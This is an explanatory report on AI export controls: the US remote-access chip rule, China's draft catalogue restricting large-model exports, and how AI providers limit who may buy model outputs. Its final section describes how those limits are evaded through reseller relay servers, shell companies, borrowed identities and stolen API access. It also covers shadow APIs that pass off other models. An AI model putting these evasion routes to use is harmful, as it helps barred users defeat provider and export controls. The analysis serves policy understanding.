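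On the broad reading, a company provides a model whenever it lets others use it. People in the industry often talk this way. Amazon Bedrock, for example, "offers" models from many developers, though its customers never receive the files. The control also covers access to computing power "to or for" a restricted-country company, including access through an intermediary, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. When a Chinese company sends a request, the chips do some computing for that company. And BIS's statement about API access lapsed with the AI Diffusion Rule.

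The narrow reading fits an ordinary API better, mainly because the broad one makes the threshold very hard to apply. TPP measures what chips could do at full speed, so it works well for a tenant with a known number of chips. But API customers share chips. A server may process requests from a Chinese company and a Brazilian one in the same fraction of a second, and the Chinese company's share changes throughout the day. BIS could count only the share that Chinese customers use, or every chip that might handle their requests. Under the second method, a single Chinese customer asking one question a day could subject a data centre with 758 H100s to the licence requirement, which BIS is unlikely to have intended.

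The broad reading is more persuasive when a provider sets chips aside for one customer. Suppose a data centre runs a model on 1,000 H100s that answer only a Chinese company's requests. The data centre holds the weights and chooses the software, but the Chinese company gets all of the computing power. If the customer also picked the model, the arrangement would differ from a rental mainly in who logs in to the machines. An operator that has just lost a Chinese tenant has an obvious reason to offer this, and could do so by downloading the tenant's published weights and selling it the model's outputs.

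Fine-tuning is a clearer case, because a provider that trains a model further on a Chinese customer's data is training a model for that customer in the ordinary sense, even if it never hands over the new weights. The threshold still matters, and most fine-tuning jobs need far fewer than 758 H100s. But a provider that sells both outputs and fine-tuning would have to track the two separately, because the rules may treat them differently.

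Whether the new rule applies also depends on where the model runs. A Chinese customer's request to a model in Virginia appears to fall outside the rule on either reading, because the chips are in the United States. If the provider sends the next request to its data centre in Singapore, the rule may apply, depending on which reading is correct.

It is unclear whether the rule covers the sale of model outputs. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027 and could define the word "provide" when it revises the rule. BIS could also tell an individual company that it needs a licence, because section 744.24 includes a new version of the is-informed procedure that Commerce used against Anthropic. Under the broad reading, an API seller would have to find out who owns each of its business customers, which most providers don't need to know for billing.

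### A thousand chips in Singapore

To see how the two tests work, suppose a Singaporean firm owns 1,000 H100 chips in one data centre, with a combined TPP of 15,832,000. The firm has no other sites, and a Chinese company wants to use the chips.

| Arrangement | Computing power for the Chinese company | New rule, section 744.24 | 2023 rule, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents all 1,000 chips | 15,832,000 TPP, or 100 per cent | Licence needed | Licence needed |
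| Rents 500 chips | 7,916,000 TPP, or exactly 50 per cent | Below the threshold | Not a majority user |
| Buys API answers from the same 1,000 chips | Depends on how BIS counts shared chips | Unresolved | Unresolved |

Renting half the chips leaves the Chinese company one chip short of needing a licence under the 2023 rule. At 501 chips, it would become the majority user and need a licence under that rule only. From 758 chips, it would need one under both rules.

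The half rental is also safe only if the firm has no other customers from restricted countries. If it rents 400 chips to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, neither uses more than half of the data centre, but WilmerHale's account of how BIS counts suggests that their access is added together. Their 800 chips have a combined TPP of 12,665,600, which is above the threshold. The same thing happens if one Chinese company rents 500 chips in Singapore and another 300 at a linked site in Malaysia.

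Now suppose the firm loads Kimi K3 onto all 1,000 chips and sells answers to anyone, and its Chinese customers use a tenth of the computing power. Under the narrow reading, the firm needs no licence for these sales. Under the broad reading, it still needs no licence if BIS counts only the share those customers use, which is about 1.6 million TPP. It would need one if BIS instead counted every chip that could handle their requests. If Chinese customers used 80 per cent of the computing power, the firm would need a licence under the broad reading whichever way BIS counted.

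The control depends on who receives the computing power, so it doesn't matter that Kimi K3 is a Chinese model. If the firm downloaded the model for its own business and sold answers only to Brazilians, it wouldn't be serving a restricted-country company. If Moonshot AI paid the firm to run the model for Moonshot's own customers, Moonshot would be receiving the computing power, wherever those customers lived.

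The same rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from those countries. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Starting out today, the Singaporean firm would therefore need a licence for new chips even if it planned to sell answers only to its neighbours.

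### Power and retroactivity

According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from avoiding controls on buying chips by using the same chips remotely in a third country. If chip controls are meant to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI companies, it makes little sense to forbid a sale but allow a rental that provides the same power. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

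WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule, which seems to regulate the service of providing computing power as well as the chips. The firm points to the 2009 opinion and to BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act. BIS replies that it is still controlling chips, because it requires a licence when a seller ships them for a forbidden use or when a later owner changes how it uses them.

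That answer works well for new sales. A seller that knows a Chinese tenant will use its chips is making an export with a known purpose, which is what end-use controls cover. The answer works less well for a data centre that bought its chips in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese company ever since, because nobody is shipping anything and the use hasn't changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. Operators that don't get the licence may "face future export restrictions", according to the text Morrison Foerster quotes. This sounds more like a threat to refuse them chips later than a finding that the rental is illegal.

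Selling model outputs is even further from a transfer of chips. If BIS applied the clause to API sellers, it would have to argue that a data centre changes the use of its chips when it accepts a Chinese customer for a service it already sells to other customers. The chips would run the same model with the same software as before. BIS could reply that it matters who the user is, as it does for physical exports, but an API customer never controls the chips and uses them only in a loose sense.

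The dispute over the 2023 rule is about whether it covered earlier deals. BIS says the rule has covered data centres with a majority Chinese user all along, and that companies which broke it should voluntarily disclose their violations. The National Law Review objects that BIS is in effect making these rentals illegal retroactively. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deals "contestable".

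The wording gives BIS some support. If a company buys chips to fill an order from one Chinese tenant, it is natural to say that it bought them for that tenant. But the phrase "for an entity" gives less support for a 50 per cent threshold, and a data centre operator in 2024 had no obvious way to know about that threshold. American courts generally don't let an agency punish a company under a rule whose meaning the company couldn't reasonably have worked out at the time. The advisory opinions would help the company's defence, as would BIS's support for a bill to cover remote access.

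A data centre whose majority tenant is Chinese now has to decide whether to report itself to BIS. Disclosure usually reduces a penalty, but it also gives BIS evidence of conduct that a court might find lawful. Katten recommends consulting a lawyer first. If BIS later decided that buyers of model outputs also count as remote users, companies whose API customers have been mostly Chinese since 2023 would face the same choice.

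## How does China's draft rule separate online service from deployment abroad?

A month before the US rule took effect, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said that foreign customers could keep using even the largest Chinese models online, but that a company that installed one of them on computers abroad would be exporting technology. MOFCOM said this when it explained Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, which it issued with the Ministry of Science and Technology. Its position was clearer than that of BIS, which left open whether a company that sells a model's answers is providing the model.

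### A draft catalogue and a duty to register

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Companies can export other technologies freely but must file the contract with the authorities, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an article on the revision by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The ministries have revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001. In 2020 they added algorithms, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US assets to an American company, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

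Announcement No. 48 would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) counts 14 proposed bans and 26 proposed licence requirements. The public could comment until 15 November, and that month Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* described the plan as a draft. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue.

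The announcement also requires anyone exporting a technology on the draft list to register the export with MOFCOM first. This duty took effect immediately, covers exports already under way on 16 October, and lasts until the revised catalogue replaces it. Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license technology in China for use abroad, or let a foreign entity become its owner or controller. MOFCOM can add other cases. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

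Registering is different from getting a licence. MOFCOM says it wants to learn what companies are exporting and guard against risks. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) found no earlier revision with a registration system and suggests that Beijing is collecting data before deciding what to license.

### Which models would need a licence?

The draft restricts the "core technology" of a large model. This includes its weights, but also source code, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), the architecture, and methods for making training or inference more efficient. A model is covered if it meets any one of these tests:

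- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the figure the United States used for weights in 2025;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which is another word for weights;
- it ranks in the global top ten for overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or some other measure.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk, which cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models exceeded 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so they often build very large models that use only a small part of the network for each token. ChinaTalk therefore considers a model's size a better guide to its abilities than the number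 of operations used to train it.

But developers choose how large to make a model. In late November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is built on a 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Z.AI is right, a model well under half the size threshold can perform as well as one above it.

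The ranking test is much harder to apply, because the draft doesn't name a ranking body. Arena, a platform where users compare anonymous answers, publishes several lists. In mid-October its highest-placed Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 16th overall but tenth for coding, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was eleventh for coding, one point behind Kimi K3, with a margin of error of 18 points. Xiaomi has no model above 2 trillion parameters, so that one point could decide whether it needs a licence. The test uses a model's rank at the time of export, so whether a licence is needed could change from week to week.

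Models rank differently on other lists. In the week of 5 to 11 October, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, were all Chinese, according to 世界新聞網's *中國AI大模型海外周調用量 連續24周超越美國稱冠*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came first, although Arena ranked it only 26th for coding. One expert warned that OpenRouter doesn't represent the whole market, but the draft's wording seems broad enough to include its ranking. Selling many cheap answers abroad could therefore make a model's weights subject to a licence, even though MOFCOM doesn't regard those sales as an export of the model.

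The proposal wouldn't cover many of these weights, because MOFCOM would exclude AI technology that has entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so its published weights wouldn't need a licence, even though the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. The exclusion wouldn't cover its training code, which Moonshot AI hasn't published.

Separate entries in the draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and require licences to export many of those trained on "important data", a broad category of information whose leak might harm national security, the economy or public safety. The important-data entry would not cover a model if such data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and the model met certain safeguards, or if the data was lawfully public. The Straits Times describes the important-data and size tests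 as a single test, but Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal list them separately, so size alone would be enough to restrict a model.

### Where MOFCOM draws the line

In its question-and-answer statement of 16 October, MOFCOM said the main question is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Deploying a restricted model abroad is therefore an export, but offering it to foreigners through an API, a website, an app or online software is not. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that the customer receives results but never the technology that produces them, which is much the same reason BIS gave in its 2014 opinion on an online software store.

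MOFCOM also excluded "lightweight" deployment on local devices, which doesn't fit its own test. If a Chinese company puts a small version of its model on a phone and sells the phone in Brazil, the weights leave China. The exclusion makes sense only if MOFCOM thinks a compressed model reveals too little to matter. MOFCOM hasn't said how small the model must be, and the law firm warns companies not to assume that calling a product an on-device model qualifies it.

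The exclusion for online service also has limits. MOFCOM mentions only restricted models in its statement, so it's unclear whether a company could sell foreigners answers from a prohibited one. The omission is more awkward because the entry on core data describes the prohibited models as ones that provide services. The exclusion also doesn't cover everything a provider sends through its API. A company that also sends customers controlled technical documents or model files has to consider those separately.

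### One model, four routes to São Paulo

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and has not published it. The model is restricted because of its size. The engineer in São Paulo could get the same answer from it in four ways.

| Route | What leaves China | Under the draft catalogue | Registration today |
|---|---|---|---|
| API from servers in China | Answers | Not an export of the model | Probably not needed |
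| API from the company's own servers abroad | A copy of the weights | Export, with automatic licensing proposed | Unclear |
| Weights licensed to a foreign cloud company | A copy of the weights | Export that needs an ordinary licence | Needed |
| Open release | Weights, to anyone | Export, with automatic licensing proposed | Apparently needed |

On the first route, the Hangzhou company can serve as many Brazilians as its chips can handle. The main drawbacks are practical. Requests travel to China and back, some customers won't want to send their data there, and the company has to use computing power in China, where advanced chips are scarce.

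Servers abroad would solve some of these problems, but installing the model on them is an export even if the company keeps full control. MOFCOM proposes to make this easy through "automatic licensing", under which a company could basically export as soon as it declares the transaction. The company needs a licence to install the model, but not for each answer it then gives a Brazilian customer.

It's less clear what counts as the company's own servers. In one answer MOFCOM referred to computing centres that Chinese companies build and operate themselves, and in another to their "own cloud" overseas. Many Chinese developers rent chips abroad instead. A company that rents a thousand chips in Singapore and controls all the software on them might say it has its own cloud, but it hasn't built a computing centre. If MOFCOM insists on the stricter description, US chip controls will make it hard to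 meet, because a Chinese company would need an American licence to buy the best chips for its own centre.

The third route is the most likely to run into trouble. A foreign cloud company would hold the weights and sell the model's outputs, much as AWS does with Claude on Bedrock. The Hangzhou company would still own the intellectual property, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out that licensing a technology can be an export, just as selling it can. The deal is also the clearest case for registration today, since the law firm gives the licensing of weights as an example. Z.AI already offers models through AWS, so this is an established way for Chinese developers to reach foreign customers.

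Open release would give every foreign cloud company the same files, yet it is regulated less strictly than a deal with one of them. Once published, the weights would be in the public domain and outside the catalogue, so the cloud company could download them and serve the engineer without a Chinese licence. This makes little sense if the aim is to keep weights inside China. It makes more sense if MOFCOM wants to support open-source AI, as it says, and is mainly worried about private deals that give one foreign company something its Chinese competitors can't have.

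Companies also can't be sure how automatic the licences will be. Akin notes that MOFCOM hasn't released all the details. The easier treatment applies only to restricted technologies, so it wouldn't help a developer whose model fell under one of the bans.

### Drug platforms and solar panels

MOFCOM said that products made with the listed technologies are not themselves controlled, and the biomedicine entries apply this to drugs. The draft would forbid a Chinese company to transfer ownership abroad of a platform, meaning a set of proprietary techniques and processes that can be used to develop many cell or gene therapies. The company could still license the technology to foreigners, do research or manufacturing for them under contract, and export technology tied to a particular drug candidate. The same terms apply to platforms for drugs based on small interfering RNA, short molecules that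 can switch off a gene.

A lot of money depends on these exceptions. Chinese companies signed more than $130 billion of deals in 2025 to license innovative drugs abroad, according to *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. A ban that covered the drugs as well as the platforms would have put much of this business at risk.

The rules for drug platforms and AI models are similar but differ on licensing. For drug platforms, the test is who owns the technology, and a foreign company can use it under licence. Licensing a restricted model's weights abroad is an export even though ownership stays in China. MOFCOM hasn't explained the difference. One plausible reason is that a licensee still needs trained staff and a suitable plant to make a cell therapy, while anyone who receives a model's weights can run them on rented chips the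 same day.

The draft's treatment of solar power is closer to the old distinction between a factory and its goods. It would ban exports of the technology for making certain advanced panels, but not exports of the panels themselves. It would also control key equipment that embodies the listed technologies, and MOFCOM noted that companies often export know-how when they install or upgrade a production line. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, a commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01, says that past Chinese exports of solar technology and production lines helped create competitors. It summarises the new policy as selling products to the world while keeping the most advanced platforms at home.

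### The first registrations and the Manus purchase

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for the open release and overseas licensing of their models. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the account repeated MOFCOM's distinction between using a model online and transferring the technology. Foreigners had long used DeepSeek's models, so the registration didn't open a new market to the company.

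The two registrations show that the process can be quick, at least for well-known companies whose success Beijing wants to advertise. They show less about who has to register. DeepSeek had no model with more than 2 trillion parameters in October, so it may have decided that it met the ranking test, or registered to be safe. Registrations, unlike licences, don't need official approval, so these two also don't show how MOFCOM would treat an application for a restricted model.

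The purchase of Manus is a better example of what Beijing wants to prevent. Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. MOFCOM reviewed the deal, and China's economic planning agency then led a security review that reversed it. Officials had to rely on their powers over investment. In ChinaTalk's view, the new category for changes of ownership or control effectively brings cases like Manus under export law, so that a company couldn't avoid the rules by moving its headquarters first.

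That may overstate the category's effect on its own. For now it requires only registration, and it applies to technology in China. If a start-up had already moved all its code and staff to Singapore, MOFCOM might have to argue that the earlier move was the export. Global Times describes a Chinese video-generation company that made a similar move, closing its Shenzhen entity and taking its whole team and technology to the United States.

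Developers have also changed what they release. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities. The draft may have contributed, since it would ban exports of certain AI tools for writing malicious code. But Z.AI was already reviewing the security of GLM-5.3 before its release in August, and American companies had been restricting their most capable cyber models for months. Alibaba may also earn more from a model that customers can't download.

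### Shared code, agents and early releases

Large companies move technology between their own offices. If the Hangzhou company has a research team in Singapore, its engineers may all share one store of source code and checkpoints. By MOFCOM's test, a restricted technology leaves China when someone in Singapore downloads it, even without a sale or contract. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to such sharing and to open releases. Automatic licensing would cover joint research that uses foreign resources, but MOFCOM hasn't said whether a company can do joint research with its own subsidiary.

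A company could keep the code in China and let the Singapore team work on it remotely, but whether that helps would depend on what the engineers could see. Someone who reads source code on a screen learns far more than a customer who receives an answer. Unlike the US deemed-export rule, MOFCOM's explanation is about technology crossing the border, so it doesn't obviously cover a foreign engineer who reads the code in Hangzhou.

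The draft lists agents separately from large models. MOFCOM excluded online service from its controls on large-model technology but didn't expressly do the same for agents. The draft would restrict agent technologies for planning tasks, using tools and coordinating several agents once they reach stated levels of performance. It would also ban exports of high-performance agents used in especially sensitive settings, such as defence or core government systems.

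An agent that works entirely on a server in China looks like any other online service. But if a customer wants it to operate the customer's own computers, the provider may have to send software that lets it do so. Software that only passes instructions to the customer's machine transfers little technology, but if it contains the part that plans the task, the provider may be exporting restricted agent technology even though the model stays in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies to check the specific performance measures, since not every agent is restricted.

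The exclusion for public technology gives developers of models that would exceed the thresholds a reason to publish before the final catalogue takes effect, as ChinaTalk points out. Rushing would leave less time for safety tests, even though MOFCOM justifies the rule partly on safety grounds. The incentive is weaker if open releases will get automatic licences anyway. Alibaba did not rush to publish its latest model, and Z.AI is behind schedule on GLM-5.5, which would have roughly 3 trillion parameters.

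### Safety, leverage or keeping companies at home

MOFCOM describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. It says non-state actors or malicious entities could use some of the listed tools to attack infrastructure and government systems. It also says controls will help keep AI under human control. Global Times adds that other countries control technology exports too, and that American limits on investment in China have pushed Chinese companies to relocate.

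Outside observers mostly see the draft as more than a routine update. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, sees a signal that Beijing won't be passive in industries where it has a growing edge, even while relations with the West are steadier. *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網, presents the draft as retaliation for US chip controls. The HK01 commentary approves of the draft for a similar reason, arguing that China now has leverage of its own.

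Safety explains the bans on malicious-code tools well, but it is a poor explanation for the ranking test, since a model can be among the most used or most cheaply trained in the world without being especially dangerous. It is also hard to reconcile with automatic licences for open release, the only route where the developer gives up all control over who uses the model.

Open release is also a problem for the bargaining theory, because Beijing can't threaten to withhold weights that anyone can download. No Chinese model made the top 20 on Arena's overall list for mid-November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Foreign companies that lost access to new Chinese models could turn to stronger American ones, though usually at a higher price.

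A simpler explanation that fits more of the draft is that Beijing wants to stop foreign companies from acquiring China's most valuable technology outright. That would account for the registration of ownership changes, the ban on selling drug platforms and the stricter treatment of private licences for weights. It would also explain why officials are relaxed about API sales, which bring in foreign revenue and leave the technology in China. But even if MOFCOM approves every open release at first, the draft would give it some leverage later, because developers would have to declare their most advanced models before publishing them and MOFCOM could narrow the cases that qualify for automatic approval.

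## How do companies restrict who may buy outputs, and how are the restrictions evaded?

US law leaves most decisions about who may buy a model's answers to the companies that sell them. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026). The three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal. Anthropic refuses to serve the same subsidiaries. All three sellers are subject to the same export rules, so the difference comes from their own terms.

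### What customers agree to

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let a business build Claude into products for its own users, but both the business and its users must follow Anthropic's policy on supported countries, which do not include China. Individuals accept the same policy in Anthropic's consumer terms. A business customer may not resell the service without Anthropic's approval, use it to train a competing model, or help anyone else do so.

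Selling a product built on Claude can be hard to distinguish from reselling Claude. A Brazilian company that sells accounting software that uses Claude is selling a product, while a company that forwards other people's requests to Claude and returns the answers unchanged is reselling. A coding tool that lets users choose Claude from several models does some of both, and its maker would be wise to ask Anthropic first.

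Anthropic restricts who can use Claude much more tightly than who can own its existing outputs. Customers own the outputs they receive, and the supported-countries policy applies to use of the service, so a Brazilian studio that wrote a video game with Claude's help can apparently sell the finished game in China.

OpenAI has similar limits on resale. Its services agreement of May 2025 forbids customers to resell or lease access to an account, and OpenAI lets only one person use each end-user account. OpenAI's *Business terms* also forbid several people to share one person's login. A version from August 2026, which ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms* reproduces in part, makes the customer solely responsible for complying with sanctions and export controls when using the service. That is reasonable for honest customers, who know better than OpenAI where their staff are, but it doesn't stop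 customers who lie. The contract also doesn't prevent BIS from pursuing either company.

Google offers its AI services in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. Google said that geographical restrictions alone can't prevent distillation, because sophisticated users can get around them.

### Who owns the customer?

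A Chinese company can get around a list of supported countries by opening a subsidiary in one of them. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) closed this loophole by barring companies whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, no major US AI company had done this before.

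Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary is no better able to refuse. It also worried that subsidiaries would use Claude to build competing models. This second concern is partly commercial. That doesn't make it wrong, but it means Anthropic would have had a reason to exclude rivals even if it saw no threat to national security.

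A Singaporean firm that a Shenzhen company owns outright fails the 50 per cent test. A firm in which two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30 per cent presumably fails too, because Anthropic refers to "companies" in the plural. The result is less clear if the Shenzhen company owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 60 per cent of the firm. The firm would fail if Anthropic traces control down the chain, but pass if it multiplies the shares, which gives 36 per cent. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify a method, but the company's broader concern is control, so a customer with this structure should assume it would fail. The percentage test doesn't cover a firm owned by a Chinese citizen living in Singapore, because it counts only shares that companies own.

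OpenAI doesn't allow use of its models from inside China, but it serves some Chinese-owned companies in countries where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse. According to the newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, OpenAI said that nationality alone should not decide who gets access, and that it wants AI built on democratic values to spread rather than systems under authoritarian governments. But Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, told the Financial Times that China-based companies shouldn't get the most advanced models from any country.

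In June 2026 OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and it reported the matter to the US government. The suspension supports OpenAI's claim that it watches these customers, but it also illustrates McGuire's concern, because OpenAI acted only after it had sold the outputs.

### Buying through a cloud company

A developer that sells through cloud companies must also put its restrictions in the contracts of those companies' customers. In March 2024, Anthropic limited customers using Claude on Google's cloud to the countries it supported (Anthropic, 2024). Amazon Bedrock customers had to accept a contract with Anthropic itself (Anthropic, 2024). The 2025 ownership test also affects people who buy through cloud companies (Outlook Business, *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*).

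Under the rules, a Chinese-owned company gains nothing by buying Claude through AWS's Bedrock service. But Anthropic doesn't see Bedrock customers' prompts, so it has to rely on AWS to notice prohibited customers.

When OpenAI blocked API users in China in July 2024, Microsoft said that eligible customers there could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, from data centres outside the country. A Chinese company that OpenAI wouldn't serve could therefore buy outputs from the same models under Microsoft's terms.

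### One model, two levels of access

Some companies also sell the same model with different safeguards to different buyers. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and again with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026. Anyone in a supported country can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A laboratory that studies a dangerous virus might apply for Mythos if Fable refuses some of its questions.

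With Fable, Anthropic relies mostly on checking requests, since it can't know much about each member of the public. With Mythos, it relies more on checking the customer. Vetting lets a provider sell answers that it considers too risky to offer everyone. An export rule that named only the underlying model would treat the two products alike, although Mythos customers can get answers that Fable customers can't.

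Tiered access also has drawbacks. An established hospital can more easily show that its work is legitimate than a researcher without an institution can. A Mythos account is also worth more to a thief or a dishonest reseller than a Fable account, so a vetting mistake does more harm.

The government sometimes chooses who gets a provider's higher tier, as its approved list for Mythos 5 showed. OpenAI also reportedly gave the government the right to approve certain customers, according to the National Law Review. A private tier system can therefore become close to government licensing.

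### How large is the resale market?

The most common way around these restrictions is to buy through a reseller. The reseller holds accounts in a permitted country and sells access to people elsewhere, routing their requests through its own servers so that the provider sees only those servers. Chinese users call these services "transfer stations".

*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 such servers in eight days of internet scans and later counted more than 80,000. The 10,867 servers were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them, so blocking one or two hosts would achieve little.

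It is hard to estimate the number of customers from the number of servers. More than 4,000 IP addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 servers in one US cluster, about 13 per server, and each address could belong to one person or a whole office. Seventeen of the servers sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API and received only 1.4 gigabytes back. Team Cymru thought this might be large-scale automated querying but couldn't read the messages. Ordinary programming could produce the same imbalance, because coding assistants often send a long file to get a short correction.

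Qian (2026) found in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that the resale market's customers include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists, some of whom pay as little as 10 per cent of the official price. Qian thinks Chinese AI companies are a small part of this market, although American officials tend to describe it as a tool of a few such companies.

Other evidence is more anecdotal. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that an occupant of one Beijing office building told reporters that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude. A shell company abroad can look like any other foreign customer. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports that some resellers have set up such companies to sign business contracts with Anthropic or AWS.

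Singapore's use of Claude is nearly six times what you would expect from its population, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*. Disguised Chinese users may account for some of this. But Singapore is rich, has many software engineers and hosts the regional offices of many foreign companies, so you can't tell from this figure how many users are disguised.

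Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 resale services and found that 40 per cent accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose in the days after American companies released new models. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, says its data can't confirm the cause. For most models, the companies themselves bar users in China, although the report attributes the bar on Claude and ChatGPT to the US government.

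Some resold access is stolen. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that researchers recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. The attackers were looking for exposed systems so they could sell access to them. Because the count covers only attacks on decoys, it doesn't measure how many real customers had access stolen.

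Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that cyberattacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Ending resale would stop only some of these attackers, since the others run open models that no provider can switch off.

### Do buyers get the model they paid for?

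Resellers offer access to Claude or GPT at a fraction of the official price, but some may be supplying a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", its term for unofficial services that claim to pass requests to well-known models. In papers from two major AI conferences, the researchers found 92 projects that used a model through an API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. By searching for the same web addresses elsewhere, they identified 17 services that had been used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who didn't disclose their identity ran 15 of the 17.

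The researchers then tested eight models at each of three popular services. They sent each model questions designed to bring out differences between models, and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. At two services, the answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

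Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37 per cent through the three services. The services didn't always cheat, though, since Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the identity test at all three.

When Zhang and colleagues tried the identity test on services they had built themselves, it wrongly flagged an honest one about 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one of 24 honest services, so error is unlikely to explain 11 flags. But the researchers chose three services for their popularity and range of models, so the results may not hold for the other 14 or for the resellers that now offer Claude.

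If substitution is common, counts of resale servers overstate how much access barred users have to the best American models. Substitution would also help explain the low prices. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* gives several other explanations, including shared subscriptions and stolen payment details. A reseller might also sell access cheaply to collect customers' conversations, which could be valuable for training models. Nobody has confirmed that resellers do this systematically, but customers have no way to stop them.

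### What a provider can check

Anthropic requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. It has expanded its identity checks and now requires biometric ones for some users. The table compares the main kinds of check.

| Check | Whom it can catch | Whom it misses | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the connection | People who connect directly from an unsupported country | People who connect through a server elsewhere | Travellers may lose access |
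| Phone number and payment card | People who have only local ones | People who use someone else's account | Some people have no card that the provider accepts |
| Identity document or face scan | People who invent an identity | People who get a real person to register for them | Someone has to store sensitive personal data |
| Company ownership | Openly registered subsidiaries | Shell companies with hidden owners | Paperwork and delay, especially for firms with foreign investors |
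| Patterns of use | Resellers with many customers on one account | Resellers who spread customers over many accounts | The provider watches what customers do, and heavy users look suspicious |

Qian found that each new check had led to a new trade in ways to evade it. Some of these trades exploit poor people for their identities or faces, so stricter checks can harm people who have never used an AI model. The resale prices also suggest that the checks haven't made access scarce. If they had, resellers with genuine access could charge more than the official price. Anthropic has acknowledged that its ban on Chinese-owned companies is hard to enforce, and announced further measures in July 2026.

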